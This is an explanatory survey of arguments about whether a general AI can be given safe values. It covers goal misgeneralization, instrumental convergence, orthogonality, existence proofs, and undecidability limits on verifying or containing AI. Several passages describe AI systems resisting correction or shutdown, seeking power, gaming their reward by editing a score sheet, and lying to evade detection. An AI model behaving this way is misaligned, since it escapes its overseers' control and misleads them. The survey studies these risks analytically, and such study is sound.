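# Whether a General AI System Can Be Given Safe Values: Impossibility Arguments, Existence Arguments and Proposed Solutions

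## What a safe value function is, and what it would take to rule one out

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. The worry behind it goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who puts a purpose into a machine should be quite sure it is the purpose they really want. Today the worry is about general AI systems, which can pursue goals competently across most domains in which humans can. Nobody has proved whether such a system can be given values that keep it safe.

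Some researchers, including Paul Christiano, are encouraged that no one has proved a safe value function impossible. Others, such as Großmann (2026) in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, think the question is all but settled in the negative. Großmann grants that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but denies that there can be a reliable guarantee that holds across open-ended conditions of use. An optimist could accept that denial and still expect people to build a safe general system. A good part of the disagreement comes from switching between different meanings of "safe" and "achievable".

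### Values, rewards and an assistant that orders supplies

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. A *value function* is whatever in the system ranks outcomes or actions and so steers its choices. It may be an explicit formula in the code or, in a neural network, a tendency spread over billions of numbers. A *reward function* is the rule that scores the system's behaviour during training. Textbooks on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a score, use "value function" more narrowly to mean the future reward a system can expect.

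The reward function and the value function need not match. Suppose a laboratory trains an AI assistant in simulation to order its supplies, and the reward function gives one point for each experiment that starts on its planned day with all its materials on the bench. After many thousands of simulated weeks, the assistant scores almost perfectly. But the simulated laboratory only ever used the same twenty reagents, so an assistant that valued having ready what the coming experiments need would have earned the same points as one that valued keeping those twenty reagents in stock.

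Suppose training happened to produce the shelf-filler. When the laboratory starts a new project, the assistant skillfully goes on buying twenty reagents that nobody uses, while the new experiments wait. The reward function was correct, and it would now give the assistant close to zero if anyone still used it to score its behavior.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced this failure in CoinRun, a simple platform video game. Their agent got 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin on the way. They call this *goal misgeneralization* and define it using a reward function R, which gives a number to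 each combination of state, action and next state. An agent misgeneralizes when it earns little R in a new setting, yet its behaviour looks more like skilled pursuit of some other reward R′ than aimless activity. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results.

A system trained with reward does not necessarily want reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A laboratory assistant of this kind would rather edit its own score sheet than supply an experiment. Training could conceivably produce such a system, but using a reward function does not show that it has.

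An ordering assistant with odd values wastes money, but the concern about general systems rests on *instrumental convergence*, the tendency for the same means to serve very different goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the means that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more exact definition, in which a means is convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not have reason to pursue it. For example, the shelf-filler, if it were clever enough, could fill more shelves if it had a bigger budget and could not be switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that "power would help" does not imply "the system will seek power", let alone "it will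 seek power to the point of catastrophe". He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. A *corrigible* system, one disposed to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, would have to be another exception to the pattern.

### Three things "safe" can mean

A system that does nothing is safe. If the laboratory assistant's value function ranks an empty order form above every other, the assistant will never buy anything. Such a system also meets formal definitions of safety. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, treats a policy π as a function from inputs to outputs, gives each output y a nonnegative harm score H(y), and calls the policy perfectly safe if H(π(x)) = 0 for every possible input x. The idle assistant meets this definition as long as an empty form harms nobody. Anyone who wants to prove that no safe value function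 exists therefore has to include usefulness in the definition, because otherwise one exists trivially.

What the laboratory wants is an assistant that does its job and causes no catastrophe. A value function that manages both is *safe enough*. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define a catastrophic outcome as a state from which no return to the desired states is possible. The laboratory can send back a thousand boxes of the wrong gloves; it cannot send back a fire. This standard leaves room for a good deal of error. As Thorstad points out, a system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would count as misaligned. To end in disaster, he argues, the error would have to be of another order: the system would have to care far too little about humans losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that a feasible amount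 of it outweighed that loss. (Whether hard optimisation can blow a small error up into a large one is a separate argument, and a serious one.)

The most demanding standard requires a value function to be right about everything humans value. An assistant with such a function would know how to weigh a doctoral student's deadline against the budget, and whether the laboratory should buy antibodies raised in rabbits. But the people in the laboratory disagree about buying the antibodies. Großmann argues that human values vary between groups, conflict and change over time, and so define no unique, fixed target. This is a strong objection to requiring complete rightness, but a much weaker one to requiring a value function that is "safe enough", since people who disagree about the antibodies can agree that the assistant should not poison the water supply.

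### Five things "achievable" can mean

*Existence*, the weakest claim, is that at least one possible value function would be safe enough, even if nobody knows which one. For the laboratory assistant, the claim is true if some way of ranking orders would keep the experiments supplied and the building intact, and it would be odd if none did. The claim is less obvious for a general system, because the value function has to be safe enough in every situation that the system's abilities can bring about.

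*Specification* means that somebody can state the value function, in code, in words or through examples, precisely enough to use. The laboratory manager's difficulties here have nothing to do with AI. She has to decide whether "what the experiments need" includes spares, and how many. She gives points for full shelves because she believes they keep experiments on schedule. Full shelves are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what she really wants, so she has put her opinion about means into what should be a statement of ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy say in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want because it leads to something else. But if the manager can't put a value function into words, that doesn't show that it doesn't exist. Similarly, a language has a correct grammar even though most native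 speakers, who use it correctly, can't state it.

*Installation* means getting the value function into a system. CoinRun shows that it can fail after specification has succeeded, since the points for the coin were exactly right. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward function had fitted both goals, reaching lines and reaching yellow things. More varied training helps. In the replication of CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that saw coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. That is encouraging, but the experimenters knew which feature to vary, whereas the laboratory did not know that it would change projects. Installation may also succeed where specification has failed, if a system learns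 from examples a value that nobody could have written down.

*Verification* means being able to check that the system has the safe values. A year of flawless orders is not enough, because the record covers only the messages that happened to arrive, and the head of the laboratory wants to know whether any message from any supplier could get the assistant to order something lethal. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes ordinary AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from alignment research, which must demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. On that view, the 0.1% of cases a system fails are more informative than the 99.9% it passes.

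A safe system may exist that nobody can verify, and this follows even from an argument for impossibility. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and in feasible time. One step in his argument is that any formal framework rich enough to describe such a system leaves some true statements unprovable, including statements that the system is safe. In those cases the system is safe, but the framework can't prove it.

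*Persistence* means that the values stay in place while the system learns, receives updates or rewrites itself. If the laboratory retrains its assistant every month on recent orders, a perfect audit in June is weak evidence about its values in July. Gumbau Mezquita extends his argument to persistence, concluding that no algorithm can determine from a system's certified safety today whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. Values may still last even if no general method can predict whether they will. But persistence is not good in itself, since the shelf-filler's values might last for decades.

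These senses depend on one another mostly in one direction. Nobody can install a safe value function that does not exist, so a proof against existence would rule out the other senses too. A proof against specification, verification or persistence would not rule out existence. But knowing that a safe system is possible does little to help a developer decide whether to switch a particular system on. The developer also needs to install a safe value function in that system and verify it well enough to have grounds for believing the installation worked.

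### What a decisive impossibility argument has to do

An *impossibility result*, or no-go result, is a proof that nothing can have a stated set of properties together, given stated assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy give Fermat's Last Theorem as a famous example: for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. No faster computer will ever find an exception. But small changes to the conditions make solutions possible. If n is 2, there are many, such as 3² + 4² = 5². If n is 3 but an error of 1 is allowed, 6, 8 and 9 work, because 6³ + 8³ = 728 and 9³ = 729, so the theorem is no obstacle for someone who needs only a near miss.

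A decisive argument against safe values has to pass four tests, and the most basic is that its conclusion follows from its premises. Brcic and Yampolskiy's table of results shows whether anyone has proved each one, and some well-known entries are marked "no", including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Yampolskiy's own result that humans cannot control a superior intelligence gets a qualified "yes", with the remark that the conditions are degenerate. According to the survey, the same proof would show that no sufficiently complex agent, humans included, can control itself, which is a reason to be suspicious of how the proof defines control.

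The premises must also hold for systems that people could build. Many of the verification results derive from Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, and no computer has unlimited memory. Gumbau Mezquita replies that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite systems either. But he concedes that one fixed finite system, at one moment, can in principle be checked, though this may take hopelessly long. The laboratory has only one assistant to check, so it does not need a procedure that works on every possible machine.

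An argument that no safe value function exists must also rule out every value function that would be safe enough, not only the perfect one or a typical one. Yao claims that the set of safe policies has measure zero, which means roughly that a policy drawn at random would have no chance of being safe. Even if this is true, many safe policies could exist, because a set of measure zero can have infinitely many members, as the whole numbers do on the number line. Training also doesn't draw policies at random. The claim is therefore at most an argument about how hard it is to install safe values, not about whether they exist.

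Finally, the argument has to hold even when the goal is low risk rather than certainty. Most of the existing results look weakest here. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that limits on proof rule out 100% guarantees of safety but leave probabilistic guarantees attainable, and they reasonably ask how much would be enough. Yao offers two replies. The first is that checking stays coNP-complete even with some tolerance for error, so, as far as anyone knows, the time needed in the worst case becomes impractically long as the system grows. But the worst case concerns the systems that are hardest to check, and engineers can try to build easier ones. Großmann, who cites this result in support of his own argument, admits that such findings do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Yao's second reply is that a more capable system can do more damage, so the error society will accept shrinks towards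 zero as capability grows without limit. That may be true, but at any actual level of capability the acceptable error is still above zero, and the limit does not establish whether engineers can achieve it.

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results by mechanism. Behind nearly all of them they see a mismatch of size, where something small has to do justice to something larger. They distinguish five forms:

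- Deduction: formal reasoning runs into its own limits. By Rice's theorem, whether a program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour is *undecidable*, which means that no single procedure can answer correctly for every program in finite time.
- Indistinguishability: different causes leave identical traces. An agent's behaviour does not reveal which part of it comes from the agent's preferences and which from the way it plans.
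- Induction: finite experience fits too many hypotheses. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well when one averages over all possible problems.
- Trade-offs: the demands conflict with one another. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once.
- Intractability: a solution exists but costs too much time or memory. Networks with a single hidden layer meet exponential difficulties in learning whether a string holds an odd or even number of ones.

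The mechanism is a fair guide to where a result will give way. Averaging over all possible problems stops mattering once the problems have some structure, as problems in the real world do. More observation will not cure indistinguishability, but an added assumption about the agent may. A trade-off loosens when one of the demands becomes a little less strict. For each of the main arguments against safe values, then, it matters both which mechanism is at work and which sense of "achievable" is under attack:

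| Argument | Sense of "achievable" it attacks |
|---|---|
| People and moral principles make conflicting demands that no single ranking can satisfy | Existence, if "safe" means right about everything; specification otherwise |
| Behaviour does not reveal what people value | Specification |
| Hard optimisation of a proxy destroys what the proxy stood for | Specification |
| A system with useful goals has reason to resist correction and shutdown | Existence of a value function that is both useful and corrigible; installation |
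| Training on the right reward function can still produce the wrong values | Installation |
| No general procedure can decide whether a system is safe | Verification |
| Learning and self-modification can change a system's values | Persistence |

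## Arguments that a safe value function exists

Mathematicians sometimes prove that a thing exists without producing an example. Such a proof for safe values would refute the strongest impossibility claim. There are at least four attempts at one, and those with the most secure premises tend to have the least useful conclusions.

### The inactive agent

The idle laboratory assistant, which prefers an empty order form to any other, is harmless but also not very clever. The argument from inactivity extends the point to a *superintelligence*, a system that far outperforms people at practically everything:

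1. A highly capable system can choose among many actions, and doing nothing is one of them.
2. Some value function ranks doing nothing first in every situation.
3. A system that always does nothing causes no catastrophe.
4. So a highly capable system with a harmless value function is possible.

In a debate on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that a superintelligence is by definition capable of almost unlimited self-improvement, so a system that disables itself is no longer a superintelligence. His opponent answered that a system better than people at everything must also be better at restraining itself. That seems right, at least for a system that still has its abilities and chooses not to use them.

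Premise 3 holds only if inaction is compared with a world that never relied on the system. If the assistant also monitors the freezers, it does harm by doing nothing while the samples thaw. With this proviso the argument works, but it shows only that a value function exists under which the system causes no catastrophe. It does not show that a useful value function exists, and so does not show that there is one that is safe enough. An idle system also does not protect anyone from another laboratory's system.

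A system can be useful even if it is idle some of the time. The essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* starts from a trading program, A, whose only goal is profit, and defines a value function U over actions rather than outcomes. U assigns 1 to copying A when A would do something legal, 1 to making no trades when A would do something illegal, and 0 to anything else. A system that maximizes U would therefore buy government bonds on Monday if A would, but if A would trade on a stolen earnings report on Tuesday, the system would do nothing until Wednesday.

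This improves on the empty order form, but U is only as safe as the law. A thousand trades that are each legal might together crash a market, and a general system could find harmful actions that no legislator has thought of. The construction also assumes that A already exists and that someone can know what A would do without letting A do it.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis* in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning something a system wants for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position along one axis tells you nothing about its position along another at right angles to it. The argument for safe values runs:

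1. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
2. At least one final goal is safe enough and is not among the exceptions that "almost" allows.
3. So a highly intelligent system with a safe enough final goal is possible.

Premise 2 is easy to overlook. There are certainly exceptions, since a system can't stay highly intelligent while successfully pursuing the goal of being stupid. A goal that demanded both usefulness and acceptance of shutdown would be another exception if the two turned out to contradict each other in a capable system.

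In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes illustrates how one learning method can serve opposite goals. With a different reward function, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, would learn suicide chess, where the aim is to lose. The example supports premise 1, but it is an easy case because the rules of both games determine exactly who has won, and nothing comparable determines whether a future is good.

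*Orthogonality is expensive* objects that a fully general system, able to take on any goal, would need prohibitive resources, because a specialised system can save effort on patterns that recur in its work. Real designs would then have to balance generality against efficiency. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) goes further and denies that anyone can in practice build an agent that optimises an arbitrary goal in the real world. It argues that for nearly every goal people care about, the agent will have to use a learned function u_θ(x), where x is a state of the world and θ stands for numbers that training adjusts. The agent would learn this function from a collection of rated states. In the laboratory, x might describe the shelves and the coming week's experiments, and the staff might rate a few thousand such descriptions. The essay admits that it cannot prove that other designs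 are impossible.

Both objections concern what people can build, so neither rules out the possibility in principle. They do make the thesis less useful to everyone, because if goals have to come from data, a system can have a safe or dangerous goal only if training can produce it.

A more radical objection denies premise 1 and holds that any sufficiently intelligent mind reasons its way to the same aims. This view has two versions, neither of them proven. If the shared aims are moral truths, intelligence is enough to make a system safe. If they amount to the growth of intelligence itself, as some enthusiasts expect, then no safe value function persists at high intelligence, and the failure of orthogonality would establish the impossibility result that pessimists currently lack.

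The best-known writers who argue from orthogonality are still pessimists. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect general AI to kill everyone, takes orthogonality and instrumental convergence as background. If high intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can go with a worthless one, and greater intelligence will not correct that goal. Training may not remove it either. Suppose developers try to build a system that maximises the amount of diamond in the world, but get one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it predicts that making diamonds is for now the best way to get more digits, it will make as many diamonds as the intended system would and score just as well in training.

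The orthogonality thesis therefore allows for both safe and dangerous systems, and it does not imply how likely either is. Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle, and *The control problem*, an essay far more doubtful than he is on this point, quotes him saying so. He is pessimistic about whether people will manage to install a safe goal, and the thesis is compatible with their failing every time.

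### Roko's lookup table

In September 2024 the blogger Roko published what he called a proof that aligned superintelligence is possible. It is nonconstructive, which means that it argues for the thing's existence without giving a way to make it. In outline:

1. Physics limits the information that a finite region can hold, so a system faces only finitely many possible inputs and has only finitely many possible outputs.
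2. A lookup table, which simply lists an output for every input, can therefore represent anything the system might do.
3. Among the outcomes that people could bring about by following instructions of limited length, at least one is best, because there are only finitely many.
4. Some lookup table gives the outputs that lead to this outcome.
5. Any computational process that achieves the best reachable outcome is an aligned superintelligence.

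Step 3 assumes a consistent ranking of outcomes. Roko sets this problem aside, saying that if people want contradictory things, nobody should be surprised that an AI cannot deliver them. If a consistent ranking exists, the finite part of the argument is simple, because any finite list ranked this way has a top entry or several tied for the top.

The table would be too large to write out. If the laboratory assistant received a single message of 100 characters from a 30-character alphabet, the table would need 30¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute a nonconstructive proof, which only has to show that the table exists mathematically.

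Readers objected most strongly to step 5. One parodied it by supposing that some method achieves the best possible outcome, calling whatever did it a superintelligence, and concluding that superintelligence can achieve the best possible outcome. Roko challenged his critics to name any further property a superintelligence must have. The critic answered that it must be more intelligent than any human in some reasonable sense, and that people who doubt alignment suspect the best futures contain no such thing. The critic's argument is stronger, because a table that holds the right script for one outcome may be useless for anything else, so it need not be a general AI system. This may not matter to a reader who cares only about the outcome, but the proof then doesn't show whether great general ability can be safe.

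Another objection is that a safe value function may be physically impossible to embody. If the world has N possible states, there are 2ᴺ functions that assign a yes or a no to each state. Since 2ᴺ is always larger than N, there are more of these functions than states of the world that could embody them, so some have no physical embodiment. Roko replied that he had claimed only that the function exists as a mathematical object. But if nothing can embody it, or any other function that would do the job, aligned superintelligence cannot be built. A real computer also takes time and gives off heat, so it changes the world whose future it is supposed to steer. Roko answered that a compact approximation of the table could think faster than a team of human advisers and give off less heat, which is plausible but no longer a proof.

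He could give a better defence. By step 3, *people* could bring about the outcome, so at least one physical embodiment of a suitable policy exists, namely those people. He would still have to show that a machine could do what they do.

The objection from time is harder to answer. People want a process that stays acceptable indefinitely, not a frozen end state, and there may be no process containing a superintelligence that keeps the risk of disaster low. One commenter imagined an advanced experiment in quantum gravity that destroys its surroundings however careful the experimenter is, and that less intelligent beings would never get far enough to try. Roko replied that the same proof works for processes, and that if people could avoid the danger, some lookup table could too. That is correct about lookup tables, but it does not establish that a system that learns and rewrites itself would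 keep following the table.

The comments on *The control problem* contain a similar dispute. One side proposes that a system act only once, probably by creating a very robust successor, so that no continuing feedback can lead it astray. The other side objects that insisting on the successor's robustness does not establish it.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Roko's proof, sketched how one might build an aligned superintelligence. His system would model both people and the world very accurately. It would predict how a representative sample of people would rate the desirability of each possible state of the world, give less weight to those whose judgement was impaired, for example by drink or addiction, and correct for changes of mind after more thought or experience. It would average the results fairly, add them up over everyone alive and over time, and lower its estimates wherever it was unsure.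 Then it would look for the best state it could reach, keeping its options open on the way and revising the plan as it learned. The sketch has gaps, which Dearnaley acknowledges jokingly, and its first step is to build the superintelligence.

A reply to Dearnaley's sketch focused on the size of the search. It argued that choosing the best of 20 local childminders by quality and cost is probably fine, but that choosing the best of all possible arrangements of matter in a cube two metres across is very dangerous, because some will score very well and be bad in ways nobody understands. The reply suggested starting with a human being instead, then holding interviews and running drug tests. Dearnaley answered that the system should be more cautious the larger the search. Picking one of 20 childminders takes just over 4 bits of selection (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3), whereas searching the cube would take more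 bits than there are molecules in a thimbleful of water, so the system would have to stay far closer to what it knows. This rule is sensible and makes his proposal much better than blind maximisation, but it works only if the system can tell roughly how wrong it might be about things it has never seen.

### The argument from humans

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, starts from a human being too. His argument is short:

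1. People can act in ways that ultimately lead to a good future.
2. A machine can in principle do anything a human brain can do.
3. So sufficiently human-like systems can probably also act in ways that lead to a good future.

Byrnes adds that if premise 1 is false, people are in trouble whatever they do about AI. Premise 2 comes from his reply to Richards, a neuroscientist who agrees with him on this point. The "probably" in the conclusion matters because the conclusion depends on what counts as human-like enough.

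Roko's *Turing test passing AI implies aligned AI* tries to show that an AI able to pass a strict enough Turing test would be aligned, rather than only probably aligned. Roko assumes that for every human H there is a machine m(H) whose outputs no detector can statistically distinguish from H's, even using 10³⁵ computing operations. He then imagines replacing the world's people with their machine counterparts one at a time, starting with the most powerful, such as the American president. If a replacement changed how things turned out, the rest of the world would have acted as a detector, which contradicts the assumption. He concludes that a world run entirely by machines would turn out just as the human one would have. He applies the same argument to the best possible team of up to 10 billion people.

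The step from one replacement to all of them has a gap, because a difference too small for any detector to notice may not be zero. If each replacement undetectably raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, eight billion replacements could, in the worst case, take that chance from nearly zero to certainty. The proof therefore needs copies so exact that the sum of all their differences is negligible. Even then, the machine world would be only as safe as the human one, which has wars.

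Exact copies would also be of limited interest to anyone who wants a superintelligence. Byrnes expects machines to surpass their human models quickly. He estimates that computer chips are 10 million times faster than brains, so even a machine 100,000 times worse than the brain at working in parallel could think 100 times faster. A month would then feel to the machine like eight years. Byrnes also warns that human social instincts have only operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed, and that people can become unstable without social contact.

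Power is a still more serious difference. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would catch, and then nothing would hold it back. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom will check. He adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble, although his power was never absolute. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real. The optimist's examples show that people can stay decent when they are partly removed from other people's judgement, but not that they would stay decent if nobody could hold them to account.

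Copying removes another human safeguard. Suppose one person in a hundred would abuse a position of great trust. A thousand different people will then include about ten abusers and 990 others who might stop them. A thousand copies of one randomly chosen person will also include ten abusers on average, but there is a 99% chance that none of the copies is an abuser and a 1% chance that all of them are, with no one else in the group to stop them.

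Even a well-meaning system might not satisfy the people it serves if it is far more capable than they are. In *Ant aligned humans*, Conitzer imagines that ants had managed to align humans with their interests. Through invented memoirs by these humans, he argues that no form of alignment would completely satisfy the ants, because humans have options for which ants have no concepts. This counts against hopes of getting alignment completely right, but a more limited demand, such as that humans not destroy the ants' nest, would be easier to meet.

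The argument from humans is strongest for systems close to people in speed, number and power, and it weakens as systems exceed people in these respects. Byrnes was asked whether a much smarter human with ordinary experience and instincts would come to want to exterminate humanity. He said he was sceptical, but mainly that he didn't know. He also expects human extinction in the scenario he is planning for, where several groups build brain-like AI within a year or two of each other. That expectation is compatible with believing that safe systems are possible, since it may be that nobody is about to build one.

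### Any reward function, some dangerous agent

A commenter on *Response to Blake Richards* claimed that he could design, for any reward function Byrnes chose, an agent that earned a huge reward compared with some baseline and also destroyed the world. This can be misread as saying that no reward function is safe, and so that no safe system can exist.

The mistake is in the order of "every" and "some". For every bridge, there is some lorry heavy enough to bring it down, because whoever picks the lorry gets to see the bridge first. It doesn't follow that every lorry brings down every bridge. Write D(A, R) for "agent A, trained with reward function R, destroys the world". The commenter's claim and the impossibility claim are then:

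- Commenter: for every R there is some A such that D(A, R).
- Impossibility: for every R and every A capable enough to be useful, D(A, R).

Only the second rules out a safe system, and the commenter did not believe it. He went on to reverse the order. If he could design the agent first, he said, there were designs that would be useful with the correct reward function and would never destroy the world with *any* reward function. There is no contradiction here, since a bicycle is safe on every bridge that some lorry would destroy. His point was that an agent's architecture matters more than its reward function. (He did also think that most superintelligent systems would be dangerous under any reward function that current methods could specify, but "most" leaves exceptions.)

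Byrnes, who made the argument from humans, doubted the reassuring half of the commenter's argument. If "useful" means only "not completely useless", he replied, the claim is true but trivial, because even a very weak agent that couldn't do demanding work would qualify. If "useful" means powerful enough to count as general AI, the commenter was claiming to have solved AI safety, and Byrnes wanted to see the details. He also objected to the opening claim, arguing that nobody can tell what an agent will do from its reward function without knowing how the agent works.

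The commenter also suspected that no well-defined loss function, the score that training minimises, would stay aligned under unlimited optimisation. Byrnes would say "maybe" rather than "probably", but he wants people to keep the possibility in mind. Even a proof of this would not show that safe values are impossible, because a system need not adopt its training score as a goal. For this reason, Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that developers do not have to find an objective that a smart agent could safely optimise directly.

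## Whether anyone can check that an AI system is safe

Even if safe AI systems are possible, people still need some way to tell whether a particular system is safe. The best-known impossibility arguments about AI are about whether this can be done, and nearly all of them derive from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. For example, a program that counts to ten stops, while one that counts upwards from one until it reaches a negative number runs forever. Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because a program that is still going after a year may stop later.

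Turing proved that no single procedure can solve this problem for every program. Suppose somebody claims to have one, a checker called H that always gives a correct answer in finite time. Anyone can then write a program called Contrary, which works like this:

1. Run H on the code of Contrary itself.
2. If H's answer is "stops", loop forever.
3. If H's answer is "runs forever", stop.

Either answer is wrong, so H cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare H to a library catalogue that records whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue works until an author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what it records. Anyone who sees H's answer knows what Contrary will do next, and only H is bound to predict it wrongly.

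In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice extended the result about stopping to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem applies to whether a program ever prints the letter X, but not to whether its code is shorter than a hundred lines, which is a property of the text that anyone can check by counting. The theorem also applies to safety, if "safe" describes what a program does.

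### From stopping to harm

The link between halting and safety is easiest to see in an example. Suppose the laboratory assistant writes small programs to place its orders, and the laboratory wants to check each one before running it. The forbidden act is ordering nerve gas. Now take any computation C and build a program around it:

1. Run C, sealed off from the outside world.
2. If C ever stops, order the nerve gas.

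Step 1 can't hurt anybody, and the program reaches the harmful step 2 if and only if C stops. So the program is safe exactly when C runs forever.

A checker that correctly sorted every program into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether a computation C stops, one could wrap it this way and give the result to the checker. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every C, no such checker exists.

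Even a short program can be hard to certify as safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. There is none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, and certifying that the program never opens the safe would require a proof.

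Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) brought the wrapping argument into the debate about AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, though they had already given the same proof in a 2016 preprint with the same title. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and every input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. The proof assumes, in the algorithm's favour, that somebody has defined harm perfectly, and it needs only one explicit harmful routine that finishes in finite time.

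To extend this to superintelligence, they also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any computation and that its language must contain a harmful operation. They conclude that containment is incomputable. But a machine can meet both conditions and be obviously harmless. One example is an interpreter that runs any program inside a sealed simulation, ignores all the program's attempts to act, and prints "finished" if the program ends. It can carry out every computation, and its language may contain a harmful operation that it never uses. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide containment for every such machine, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular machine is safe.

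The 2021 paper also defines containment unusually strictly. A control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A box that lets nothing out doesn't count, because it blocks harmless actions too. The paper's claim is weaker than its title suggests in another way, since it allows that approximate methods could, in the best case, bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero.

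### Checkers that must sometimes answer "don't know"

A checker that may abstain escapes Turing's contradiction, because it can decline to answer about Contrary. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, ask what abstaining costs. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
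- A group of people *trusts* the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three. In the simplest version, a system A always finishes and uses no randomness. A program G runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A outputs that G always stops, and otherwise stops at once. If A is accurate, it cannot output that G stops, because G would then loop forever. So A outputs something else, and G stops. People who trust A to be accurate can use this reasoning as a short proof that G stops, but A can never output that answer.

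The people here have an advantage over A only because they observe it from outside, not because they are cleverer. Similarly, if a truthful person is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?", she can't answer yes or no without being wrong, but anyone watching her stay silent can see that she didn't answer no.

The result also holds for several variants of the problem. When the question is whether a program stops within T steps, there is a program with a proof of a few lines that it doesn't, but A must answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for almost T steps. The theorem also holds for checking whether other programs enter harmful states, provided that A always finishes and never enters such states itself. It holds even when A only has to give probabilities that are right to within 0.25. In that case, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but A abstains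 on it every time.

These results do little to weaken the hope for safe systems. Under the definition of human-level reasoning, a single missed problem disqualifies a system, and no individual human would pass, since everybody misses proofs that somebody else can find. Panigrahy and Sharan call their results worst-case and accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A laboratory whose checker returns "don't know" about G can decline to run G.

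### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which may read the code and run it for as long as it likes before admitting it. He considers three rules: a program must never open the safe, it must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received, and it must eventually answer every customer. For each rule, he asks whether two complete rulebooks could exist, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, with every verdict backed by a "receipt", meaning finite evidence that a machine can check.

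If a program is supposed to keep a safe closed, any violation can be proved by giving the number of steps the program takes to open it, say 4,012. Anyone can check this by running the program for that many steps. Many programs that keep the safe closed can also be proved to do so, but no single set of rules for checking proofs can cover them all. A program can run any computation and open the safe only if the computation finishes, so the safe stays closed exactly when the computation never ends. If every such safe program had a proof, searching for the proof while running the computation would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

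Confidentiality is worse, because neither half is possible. Consider a program that runs C and publishes the secret if C stops. It keeps the secret exactly when C never stops, so there can't be receipts for all the programs that comply. Now consider one that publishes a zero at once if it has received memo A, but if it has received memo B, runs C first and publishes the zero only when C stops. If C never stops, one report contains a zero and the other stays blank for ever, which gives the memo away. But nobody looking at a blank page can tell whether it will stay blank, so there can't be receipts for all leaks either. (An observer in this model compares whole reports and pays no attention to timing. With a stopwatch the results might differ.)

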